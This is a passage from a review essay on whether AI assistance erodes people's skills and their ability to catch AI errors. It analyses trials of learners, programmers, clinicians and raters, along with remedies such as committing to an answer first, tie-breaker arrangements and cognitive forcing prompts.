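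Of the quiz's three kinds of question, the gap was largest on debugging, which means finding an error in code and its cause. Programmers without AI had practised this, because they made more errors during the tasks and fixed them alone. Of the skills tested, debugging is also the closest to what an overseer of AI-written code needs. However, Shen and Tamkin had not planned this breakdown in advance, and with so few questions of each kind, the result could easily have been different.

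More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, although Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes them as mostly junior in its summary. The people without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience, so never-skilling is not confined to people at the start of their careers. A programmer with ten years' experience is still a novice with each new library her employer adopts, and if AI writes the code that uses it, she may never learn to check that code.

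Shen and Tamkin also had trouble keeping their control group away from AI. In an early pilot, 35 per cent of the people told not to use AI used it anyway. In another pilot, with stricter warnings, about 25 per cent did. For the main trial, the researchers moved to a different recruitment platform and watched recordings of the participants' screens.

### Ten minutes of help with fractions

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested people on skills they already had. They recruited 1,222 adults in the United States through an online platform for three experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. In each experiment, half the participants worked through a series of problems with OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given it the solutions to the fraction problems, so a participant could type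 "answer?" and receive the right one. The researchers then removed the sidebar without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. Each session took about 13 to 15 minutes.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | −0.45 |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.20 |
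| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 |

The effect size is the difference between the groups divided by the typical spread of scores (the standard deviation), which lets readers compare results across different tests.

The 17-point gap in the original fractions experiment is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. Weak participants with AI could pass this filter by copying answers, while weak participants without AI could not. The exclusions removed 26 per cent of the control group but only 3 per cent of the AI group, which left more weak participants in the AI group. In the improved design, the researchers screened everyone with a short test before the AI appeared, and the gap shrank to 6 points.

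Adults do not forget fractions in ten minutes, so something other than knowledge must have changed. The control group may have done better because it had just warmed up on a dozen problems, while most of the AI group had not. The AI group may also have made less effort. Participants could skip any problem, and those who had lost the AI skipped more in all three experiments (20 per cent against 11, 10 against 7, and 8 against 1), though chance could explain the difference in the improved fractions design. Skipping accounts for only part of the gap in that experiment, since the AI group solved about 79 per cent of the problems it attempted and the control group about 83.

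Liu and colleagues suggest that a few minutes of instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone feels harder than before. Budzyń and colleagues offered a similar explanation for the Polish endoscopists, who may have searched less carefully when the AI was off. But Liu's participants had little reason to persist, because they earned the same fixed fee whether they answered or skipped. Some may simply have been annoyed to lose a useful tool. Doctors treating patients have better reasons to make an effort.

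### Asking for answers and asking for hints

In the improved fractions experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said afterwards that they had mainly used the AI to get answers, and 27 per cent said they had asked for hints or clarification. When they worked alone, those who had sought answers solved 65 per cent of the problems and those who had sought hints solved 76 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for the control group. This pattern suggests but does not establish that getting answers from the AI harms unaided skill while getting hints does not.

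The results for the remaining 12 per cent of the AI group cast doubt on this. They said they had not used the AI at all, yet they solved 89 per cent of the problems, 12 percentage points more than the control group. The AI can hardly have caused that difference, so they were probably better at fractions or more determined to begin with. Similar differences between participants could also explain the 11-point gap between hint-seekers and answer-seekers. Liu and colleagues point out that all these groups had done about equally well on the initial test, but that test consisted of three easy problems, on which good and middling participants would often have scored the same.

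The programmers' recordings raise the same difficulty. Shen and Tamkin sorted the people who had AI by how they used it.

| Use of the AI assistant | People | Minutes taken | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 7 | 22 | 65% |
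| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Started with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find or check errors again and again | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69 per cent, slightly more than the programmers without AI, while the 12 in the bottom three averaged about 33 per cent. The two people who had the AI write code and then questioned it scored more than twice as high as the four who only had it write code. With so few people, this difference is only suggestive, and how well people understood the task may have affected how they used the AI, rather than the reverse. Someone who is lost will ask the AI to fix one error after another, and would probably have done badly on the quiz without it.

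Only the Turkish trial randomly assigned the two kinds of help, and students who got hints scored about 5 marks higher on the exam than those who could get answers. But the kind of help was not the only difference between the groups, because GPT Tutor also had the correct solutions and GPT Base did not. In the fractions experiments, GPT-5 had the correct solutions and gave them out freely, and its users still did worse when they worked alone. Accuracy by itself therefore does not seem to protect learners, which makes it more likely that withholding answers did in GPT Tutor's case. It also means that better models will not solve the problem merely by making fewer mistakes.

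Hints protected the Turkish students from harm but did not teach them more than a textbook did. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026), which describes a university's own AI tutor, warns against reading that result as a gain. It also cites a trial by Kestin and colleagues in which physics undergraduates learned more from a carefully designed AI tutor than from a class with active discussion. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help on mathematics skills* reports a trial of 274 people in which those who received help written by ChatGPT gained 17 per cent, and those who received no help gained 1.85 per cent. A tutor's apparent benefit depends partly on the alternative, because it is easier to improve on no help at all than on a textbook and a teacher's worked example.

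### Trials that found no harm, or a benefit

An ordinary chatbot can also help people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 210 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Half were allowed to use ChatGPT however they liked. On a short test afterwards, taken without AI, these students answered 62.6 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 56.3 per cent for the others, an effect of 0.25 standard deviations.

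Part of that benefit came from cheating. Proctors' observations and the students' own admissions suggest that about 18 per cent of the students with AI access broke the rules on the tests, compared with 5 per cent of the others. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating accounts for about 40 per cent of the immediate effect, which would leave about 0.15 standard deviations. In the fractions experiments, cheating could instead have made the harm look smaller than it was. If people who had just lost an AI were more likely to open another one secretly, their scores would overstate their unaided skill.

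The students at Middlebury mostly asked ChatGPT to explain things, and few had it draft their essays. Those who mainly sought explanations did better on the test. Students who mainly had it draft text handed in better essays but had no advantage when they wrote on their own a week later. Because the students chose how to use ChatGPT, this comparison is no better as evidence than the programmers' patterns.

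The type of task probably matters as well. The Middlebury test covered facts and concepts, which students can learn from a clear explanation, so a chatbot that explains the material adds to what they get from reading. Solving equations and debugging code depend more on practice, which students lose when a tool does the exercises for them. This difference would explain much of the disagreement between the trials, although nobody has yet varied only the task.

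Several other trials found no clear difference in either direction:

- Bassner and colleagues compared a specialized programming tutor, ChatGPT and no AI, and found no significant difference in how much students learned, according to *Can AI Guide Testing Without Generating Tests?* (2026).
- In a trial of 117 people, those with ChatGPT wrote better essays but gained no more knowledge and no less. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such experiments, adds that they also monitored their own work less.
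- Karny and colleagues found that AI helped people while they had it and left no trace afterwards, good or bad, according to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026).

These results are weaker evidence of safety than they look. The harm to the Turkish students was about 0.19 standard deviations. A trial that splits 117 people into two equal groups would miss an effect of that size more than 80% of the time.

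Averaging results across studies does not settle the question either. *Generative AI in higher education*, a meta-analysis of 33 studies, found that AI improved students' intellectual outcomes on average, but the results varied widely and some of the studies did not assign students at random. Contractor and Reyes surveyed 20 papers and kept only randomized trials that compared AI with no AI, tested people unaided and reported a usable effect size. Four papers remained, with effects from −0.19 standard deviations (the Turkish students with GPT Base) to 0.42. These results differ so much that their average would not describe any actual way of using AI.

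### Two days, a week and 45 days later

Most of these tests came within minutes of the practice, so they don't show whether the gap lasts. A few trials have tested this. Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, had 55 computing students write three short programs, some with ChatGPT and some with ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group's programs scored 89 per cent and the web search group's scored 69. When the students answered questions about the tasks from memory, the web search group scored higher.

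| | Recall at once | Recall after 48 hours |
|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT | 41% | 39% |
| With web search | 53% | 52% |

Both groups forgot very little over two days, and at about the same rate. The students with ChatGPT had learned less in the first place, which is the pattern of never-skilling. But the questions mixed general concepts with details of the students' own programs, and a student who cannot recall how she handled an unusual input may still be able to write the next program. Bergh and colleagues also cite an early study of Python beginners in which retention did not differ significantly with or without AI, either immediately or a week later.

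At Middlebury, students who had been allowed AI were still ahead after a week, but their lead had shrunk from 6.3 percentage points to 3.7. The paper gives the later lead as 0.20 standard deviations in one place and 0.27 in another. Chance is a somewhat more plausible explanation for this smaller lead than for the initial one. Students with low grades had gained the most at first but kept almost none of that gain, while the lead among students with high grades grew over the week.

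The trial with the longest delay between study and testing is by Barcaui, as summarized in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*. About 120 undergraduates studied either with an unrestricted chatbot or by traditional means. On a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower. A shortfall from AI-assisted study can therefore last for weeks, at least when students aren't prompted to review the material.

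A gap in unaided skill can last without growing. To find out whether the effects of AI accumulate, researchers would have to give people AI repeatedly for months and compare them with people who never had it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes a study by Rani and colleagues that followed people for several weeks and found that their accuracy on new items, measured immediately after they used AI, declined over that time. The study had no group without AI, so boredom or harder items could have caused the decline.

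*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses data from a commercial mathematics platform over the eleven quarters since ChatGPT appeared. It compares problems that students can easily hand to an AI with problems they cannot, and supervised work with unsupervised work, and concludes that AI has reduced both the time students spend on problems and what they learn from them. The study was not randomized, so other changes over those years could have contributed. But its conclusion agrees with the Turkish trial's, and it comes from a much larger study of students who used AI as they pleased.

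### Learners, experts and overseers

These trials apply more to the couple who arrived in the flood-warning town after the warning service began than to the old man who could once read the stream. The Turkish students and the programmers were learning something new, and those who let the AI do the work learned less. Nobody in these trials had spent years mastering a skill and then years without using it. The adults who solved fractions come closest, but their brief lapse looks more like reduced effort than lost knowledge.

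In principle, a hospital network could run a randomized trial of deskilling. It could give an AI tool to half of its experienced doctors, chosen at random, and test all of them without it every few months. If the network already planned to introduce the tool in stages, the doctors still waiting for it could be the comparison group. The trial would have to run for a year or more, and the network would have to withhold the tool from the comparison group even if it seemed to be helping patients.

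These trials also measure unaided performance rather than the share of AI errors people catch, which matters more for oversight. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* argues that none of the existing trials can replace one that tests, after a delay, whether people can still verify an answer.

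## Experiments on catching the system's mistakes

To measure a catch rate, researchers often mix planted errors with correct advice and count how often people reject the errors. Others use the errors a real system makes on questions with known answers. Planted errors are easier to study, but they may be more frequent or more obvious than the errors people meet at work.

### Recruiters with better and worse algorithms

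Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested whether people make less effort when they have a better AI. The idea comes from a simple model in which someone who receives advice can either accept it or make the effort to find the right answer. She makes the effort only when the advice leaves her unsure enough. A more accurate system leaves her unsure less often, so she checks less, and the two together can make more mistakes than they would with a system so poor that she always checked.

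Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters to review 44 applications each for a software job and decide whether each applicant's mathematical ability was above a certain level. The applications used data from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. He randomly assigned each recruiter an algorithm that was right always, about 85 per cent of the time or about 75 per cent of the time, or no algorithm. The recruiters knew how accurate their algorithm was, practised on 12 applications with feedback, and could earn a bonus for accuracy on the rest.

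Recruiters with any of the algorithms did better than those without one. Those with the 75 per cent algorithm spent longer on each application than those with the 85 per cent one, followed the advice less often, and were more accurate. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant on a ten-point score that accounted for recruiters' confidence, but not on a plain count of right and wrong decisions. The evidence that the 85 per cent algorithm reduced recruiters' effort is therefore stronger than the evidence that it reduced their accuracy.

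Even a tie between the two groups would have been surprising, because someone who followed the better algorithm blindly would have been right 85 times in 100. To match that with the worse algorithm, a recruiter had to correct ten of its 25 errors without overriding any of its correct answers. Recruiters with the better algorithm may also have overridden some of its good advice, as those with the perfect algorithm sometimes did.

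The result came mainly from recruiters who described themselves as experienced. They did better than less experienced recruiters with the 75 per cent algorithm, and worse with the other two. Dell'Acqua concludes that experts are more likely to improve on the advice when they depart from it. But departing from perfect advice can only do harm, so experience may have made recruiters more willing to disagree without making them much better at judging when they should.

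### Radiologists and false findings

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. The radiologists believed that the suggested ratings they saw came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 deliberately wrong.

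| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists looked equally good when the system's suggestions were right, and differed only when the suggestions were wrong. This is what one would expect if good advice makes differences in skill hard to see. The most experienced radiologists caught more than twice as many of the system's errors as the least experienced, but still missed over half.

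The experiment cannot show how many of these errors the radiologists could have caught on their own. Their scores when the suggestions were correct do not measure unaided performance, because they had the right answer in front of them. The suggestions were also wrong 30 per cent of the time, which gave the radiologists more reason to be suspicious than a good commercial tool would. They might therefore catch an even smaller share of errors at work.

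In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans both with and without AI findings. On some scans, the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery). Inexperienced readers rated 63 per cent of those scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23 per cent when they saw the false findings. The share fell from 60 to 47 per cent for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63 per cent for very experienced readers.

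Experience therefore fully protected readers from the AI's mistakes in this study, but only partly in the mammography study. This study had only nine readers, so the result could reflect a few unusually confident people. The tasks also differ. A reader can look at the spot where the AI has marked an aneurysm and see a normal artery, but a mammogram rating is a matter of degree, and a suggestion one step away from the reader's own rating may seem just as reasonable.

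### Doctors and language models

Unlike software that only marks a scan, a language model can generate arguments for a wrong answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in summer 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

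Physicians offered error-free recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered recommendations containing errors scored 73.3 per cent. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the scores cover all six cases and the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the gap in those three was about 28 points. About 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the errors lowered the group's average score even though some physicians probably never saw them.

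The course did not fully protect physicians from flawed AI advice. It may still have helped, but the trial cannot show whether it did because there was no untrained group for comparison. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used a system's own errors instead of planted ones. They asked 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries to answer 16 questions each. Physicians first answered each question alone, then saw the answer and sources of an AI system called CORA, and could then change their answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. Their reported counts can be combined to compare physicians' answers when CORA was right with those when it was wrong.

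| CORA's answer | Decisions | Physician right alone | Physician right after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| Wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |

CORA clearly helped overall, because it was right seven times as often as it was wrong. But when it was wrong, physicians lost about a third of the correct answers they would otherwise have given. They might have lost more if they had not had to commit to an answer before seeing CORA's. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that people agree with an AI more readily when they see its decision before forming their own.

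Physicians also said whether each source supported CORA's answer. When their own answer had been right and CORA's was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support CORA, but in only eight of 23 if at least one did. These numbers are small, and a physician who had begun to doubt her own answer may have been more inclined to see support for CORA in the sources. Relying on the sources was still reasonable, because on questions that three physicians had rated, CORA was right 93 per cent of the time when most of them thought a source supported its answer, and 66 per cent otherwise.

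It is less clear whether showing a model's reasoning helps people catch its errors. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, or a ranked list of five possible diagnoses. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, they repeated it 30 per cent of the time, about as often as those who saw little or no explanation. Those who saw the list repeated a wrong top diagnosis in 63 to 80 per cent of cases.

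The last result is odd, because a list of alternatives ought to encourage doubt. This may be partly because GPT-4 made different errors in different formats. It was wrong on 35 per cent of the cases when it listed five diagnoses and on 20 per cent when it reasoned step by step. Some radiologists would also have reached the same wrong diagnosis without the model. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who received a biased answer often failed to improve or got worse, and seeing the model's reasoning did not help, but the study's estimates are extremely imprecise.

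Wrong advice did much less damage in a trial of AI help for pathologists, who examine tissue under a microscope. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 5,264 readings, in which the model's prediction was wrong 120 times. Only 12 readings, one in ten of the errors, met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction, although the theory predicts that people will relax when errors are this rare. However, we can't calculate from these 12 cases how often pathologists caught the model's mistakes, because they may have been wrong on many of the other 108 both with and without AI. A trial also can't show what pathologists would do after years with a tool that is right 98 per cent of the time.

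### Checking AI output with AI help

Companies that train AI models pay people to judge the models' output, which gets harder as the models improve. An AI assistant might help these people, or they might just copy its answers. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) compared ten arrangements at Google DeepMind for judging whether sentences written by the company's Gemini models were accurate. The human judges were recruited online. An AI that searched the web for evidence judged 87.7 per cent of 1,918 sentences correctly, while individuals working alone judged about 75.1 per cent correctly.

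People were still useful where the AI's confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where it was lowest, the AI was right 60.5 per cent of the time and a majority vote of people was right 71.3 per cent of the time. Using the AI's rating where its confidence was high and the people's vote elsewhere raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3 per cent.

Jain and colleagues then gave different groups different parts of the AI's work. On the 280 hard sentences, people who saw only its search results and the passages it had selected were more accurate than unaided people when the AI's verdict was right (79.3 per cent against 71.3) and no less accurate when it was wrong (64.0 against 61.5). People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict reached about 86 per cent when it was right, but were significantly less accurate than unaided people when it was wrong. The gain and the loss largely cancelled out,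 so the fuller help did not clearly improve accuracy overall.

The likely reason is that selected passages can be useful even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from them. A person who sees only the passages must reach her own conclusion and can still notice that they don't support the sentence, whereas a verdict lets her stop earlier. Showing people an argument for each verdict neither helped nor hurt, perhaps because they ignored both. The AI combined with votes from people who had seen the evidence scored 91.3 per cent, compared with 87.7 for the AI alone.

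The benefit did not last. In a later round, after many of the raters had gained practice, people working alone were right about 82.7 per cent of all the sentences. The selected evidence no longer helped them on the hard ones, and seeing the AI's verdict with its confidence made them less accurate than people with no help. Greater skill had not stopped them from deferring. The same amount of deference also costs more as people improve, because they have more correct answers to give up. (The later raters came from the same pool but were not all the same people, so some of the improvement may reflect weaker raters leaving.)

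People can miss an AI's error without adopting it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts disputed 44 per cent of the planted errors and 10 per cent of the correct ratings. They caught 29 per cent of two-point errors and 55 per cent of four-point errors. They rarely changed their own ratings after seeing the AI's, so they seldom adopted the errors they missed.

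A false-alarm rate of 10 per cent becomes a bigger problem as the AI makes fewer mistakes. If 5 per cent of the AI's ratings were wrong, these experts would catch about 2.2 errors in every 100 ratings and dispute 9.5 correct ones. Fewer than one in five of their objections would be justified, so whoever receives the objections might reasonably start to ignore them.

### Whether skill raises the catch rate

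The case for keeping people skilled assumes that less skilled people catch fewer errors, but few of the studies so far in this inquiry measure both skill and error-catching in the same people. Comparisons of experienced and inexperienced people are a rough substitute, and they usually find that inexperienced people catch fewer errors. *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* tested 50 general practitioners with a fictitious AI that diagnosed skin lesions. Only 10 per cent correctly rejected its wrong diagnosis, and those with some knowledge of dermatology did better. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer more when an output is harder to check.

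But experience gives readers more than skill. In the aneurysm study, the three groups did about equally well without AI on the scans that later carried false findings, yet they responded to those findings very differently. Something other than better unaided performance on those scans protected the most experienced readers. They may have been more confident in what they saw, or more used to false alarms.

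People can also catch more of a system's mistakes by rejecting more of its advice, right or wrong. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Shaoshan Liu, 2026) reanalysed five experiments that recorded people's answers before and after AI advice. In one of them, 244 people made judgements about art. Those who did best when the advice was wrong tended to do worse when it was right (a correlation of −0.42). They rejected more advice of both kinds, much as the experienced recruiters seem to have done.

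Experiments that record people's answers before they see the advice give the most direct evidence, because they measure unaided performance and the catch rate in the same people on the same cases. In Chanda's experiment, physicians caught CORA's mistakes only when they had first answered correctly on their own. Of the 92 questions that CORA got wrong, they had answered 48 correctly alone, and they kept 31 of those answers (about two-thirds) after seeing its advice. They had answered the other 44 incorrectly, and none of their final answers to those were correct.

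These figures give a rough idea of how much deskilling might reduce the catch rate. Suppose the physicians forgot enough to get ten of those 48 questions wrong, but still kept 65 per cent of their remaining right answers. They would then catch about 25 of CORA's 92 errors instead of 31, and the catch rate would fall from 34 to 27 per cent. It could fall further if people who know less also trust themselves less. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found some sign that confidence matters when language models argue with people about reasoning questions. People who had been confident in their first answer were easier to persuade of the truth than of a falsehood, while the others were about as easy to persuade of either.

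Chanda's figures still don't separate the effect of people's knowledge from the effect of question difficulty. The same problem affects another of the experiments that Liu reanalysed, in which 258 people planned trips in six versions of a task. On problems with misleading advice, scores after seeing the advice ranged from 21 to 72 per cent across the versions and closely followed the scores before it. But this pattern is across task versions rather than individual people, so it doesn't show whether better planners also did better after seeing misleading advice.

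None of these comparisons changes anybody's skill. Shen and Tamkin's trial did, and programmers who had practised without AI were better at debugging afterwards, but the trial didn't then give them an AI's wrong answer to check. Researchers could easily add that step by giving both groups the same advice with planted errors, asking for an answer before and after each piece of advice, and seeing whether the group that learned less also caught fewer of the errors.

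### Deference or inability

A person can miss a system's error because she deferred to the system or because she could not have caught the error. Chanda's physicians missed 61 errors. On their own, they had been right in 17 of those cases and wrong in the other 44. An alert that made every physician keep her own right answers would have recovered only the 17, raising the catch rate from 34 to 52 per cent. To catch the rest, the physicians would have needed more knowledge, or perhaps only more thought, since someone who answers a quiz question wrongly may find the right answer once she knows there is a mistake.

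The proportions were similar among the 223 dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, which Liu also reanalysed. On skin images with misleading advice, the dermatologists were right 51 per cent of the time before seeing the advice and 44 per cent afterwards, so most of their errors were present before they saw it. However, the researchers may have put the misleading advice on unusually hard images. If the dermatologists only had to choose between benign and malignant, they would have scored about as well by guessing as they did before seeing the advice.

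Deference is much clearer among the chess players in another of Liu's datasets. One group received advice that was right 80 per cent of the time for 20 problems and 20 per cent of the time for the next ten. In the first five problems after the change, the share of their final moves that were good fell from 70 per cent to 21 per cent. The moves they chose before seeing the advice got no worse, so they had not lost any ability. The share rose to 33 per cent in the last five problems, so they had begun to notice the change. Liu measures this recovery against the original 70 per cent, which is a demanding standard because good advice had produced some of that score.

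People can drop their deference quickly if they learn that the advice is bad. Jones and colleagues had people chat about five questions with a language model that always argued for the wrong answer or one that always argued for the right answer. When participants were not told the right answers, the wrong model persuaded them 48 per cent of the time and the right one 38 per cent. When they saw the right answer after each conversation, the wrong model persuaded them 21 per cent of the time and the right one 67 per cent. Students in a preliminary test got only 47 per cent of the questions right, so most people could hardly have judged the advice from their own knowledge.

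Each question had only two possible answers, so anyone who had learned that the model was always wrong could choose the other one. A doctor who distrusts a diagnosis has dozens of others to consider. She would look again, but she would still have to know what to look for. She may also never find out that the advice was wrong, and without that feedback Jones's participants did not learn to distrust the model.

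*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested an alert with 72 physicians trained in AI. They diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on how accurate three other language models rated the recommendation. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light did not teach them any medicine, so some of them must already have had diagnostic ability that they would not have used without it.

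The gain is only about half the size of the harm that planted errors caused in the earlier Pakistani trial, but one figure can't be subtracted from the other because the trials used different physicians and a different model. The alert may also work less well outside the experiment. The researchers inserted the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations, so there was no particular reason for the three other models to share them. When models make the same mistake on their own, as they often do, the light may be green when a physician most needs a warning.

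## Trials of ways to keep people competent

The traffic light prompted some physicians to use diagnostic ability they already had. A simpler remedy is to ask everyone for their answer before the system gives its own, so that they use this ability on every case.

### Answering before the system does

Asking a doctor what a scan shows before she sees the system's answer is mainly a way to reduce deference. She will notice if the system disagrees with her, whereas if she sees its answer first, she has nothing to compare it with unless she works through the case anyway. Answering first also gives her practice, so it might slow deskilling, and it makes newcomers attempt work that the system would otherwise do for them. The oil company Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem before they use AI, according to Singh and colleagues. But nobody seems to have followed people who work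 this way for long enough to see whether they keep or gain skill.

The evidence on deference is better. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, reviews research in which people made single decisions with AI advice. Making people commit to a judgement first, or withholding some information from them, reduced automation bias more reliably than explaining the advice did. The results for doctors are less clear. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized trial by Everett and colleagues that compared AI as a first opinion with AI as a second opinion. Both led to better diagnoses than conventional resources, but doctors and AI together did not clearly beat the AI alone. Overall diagnostic scores also do not measure how often doctors catch the AI's errors.

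People who have already committed to an answer can be too slow to change it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examined what people did when an AI contradicted an answer they had already given. If their own answer was right, they kept it 80 per cent of the time. If it was wrong and the AI was right, they switched only 34 per cent of the time. By these figures, in every 100 cases people kept about 14 wrong answers that the AI could have corrected and gave up about three right ones, so they made more errors by keeping their own answers than by deferring to the AI.

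The method also only suits tasks that leave people time to make their own judgment before they see the AI's. A radiologist can write down her reading before the AI's appears, but an endoscopist sees the AI's marks while she is still searching.

### Two independent answers and a tie-breaker

Berger and colleagues propose that one person and the AI judge each case separately, with no advice from the AI. If they agree, that answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides, also without the AI's advice.

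Instead of running a live trial, the researchers used ten datasets of either-or judgements, on subjects such as skin cancer, colonoscopy, faked videos and rearrest, to calculate what would have happened if people who had judged without AI had used this arrangement. The arrangement was more accurate than AI advice in all ten, by 4.45 percentage points overall. In the five datasets that recorded the same people with and without advice, the least accurate third gained 8 points and the most accurate third 1.9.

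However, when the AI was wrong, the final decision under this arrangement was right about 12 percentage points less often than when people simply received advice.

| First person and AI disagree | Right in the end, with AI advice | Right in the end, with a tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, person wrong | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong, person right | 80% | 47% |

The tie-breaker still made fewer errors overall because the AI was right in 77 per cent of cases. A hospital that wants the fewest total errors should prefer the tie-breaker, but one that mainly fears a rare failure of the AI might not, because the tie-breaker performs worst when the AI fails.

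The table also suggests that people and AI tend to find the same cases hard. If their errors were independent, tie-breakers would have been right about equally often in both rows. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a companion paper on the method, reports that the method's success appears to depend on uncorrelated decisions. *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, Science of Intelligence's summary of a study of over 40,000 diagnoses, reports that groups of several people and several models did best. This may be because adding judges makes it more likely that someone's errors differ.

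Combining judgements this way amounts to a majority vote of two people and the AI. Suppose each person is right with probability *p* and the AI with probability *a*, all independently. The vote improves on the AI alone if both people are right when the AI is wrong more often than both are wrong when it is right:

(1 − *a*)*p*² > *a*(1 − *p*)²

Two people who are each right 80 per cent of the time can improve on an AI whose accuracy is below about 94 per cent. If they are each right only 70 per cent of the time, that limit drops to about 84 per cent. With an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time, the first pair would raise accuracy to about 93 per cent and the second would lower it to about 87 per cent. Because nobody sees the AI's answer before judging, this remedy removes deference and exercises unaided skill, but it also depends entirely on that skill. Berger and colleagues did not measure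 whether people stay skilled as a result.

The arrangement needed an additional person, the tie-breaker, in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset. Berger and colleagues suggest saving senior staff for this role. When the tie-breaker came from the least accurate third, the arrangement did worse than ordinary advice.

### Prompts that make people think

An easier way to interrupt quick acceptance of an AI's suggestion is a prompt, such as a checklist, an enforced pause or a request to name an alternative diagnosis. Designers call these "cognitive forcing functions". *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reviews research in which people who had to consider why an AI's suggestion might be wrong over-relied on it significantly less often than people who saw ordinary explanations. People who accept fewer wrong suggestions catch a larger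 share of the AI's errors, but this improves their accuracy only if they do not also start rejecting too many correct suggestions.

The prompts do not always work. *AI Watchdog* reports that three of them failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. They were especially ineffective for people who do not much enjoy thinking hard, who may be the most likely to accept advice without examining it.

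Prompts are meant to reduce deference to the AI, and they can do little for people who lack the knowledge to find a better answer. For example, a prompt might make a physician think again about a skin lesion without teaching her the dermatology she needs to diagnose it.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* notes that users often found the most effective prompts frustrating, complex or cumbersome, and that too much disruption can make people perform worse. A doctor who sees the same question 50 times a day may learn to click through it, which would add approval fatigue to the problem the prompt was meant to solve. Single-decision experiments are too short to show whether this happens.

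### Scheduled work without the system

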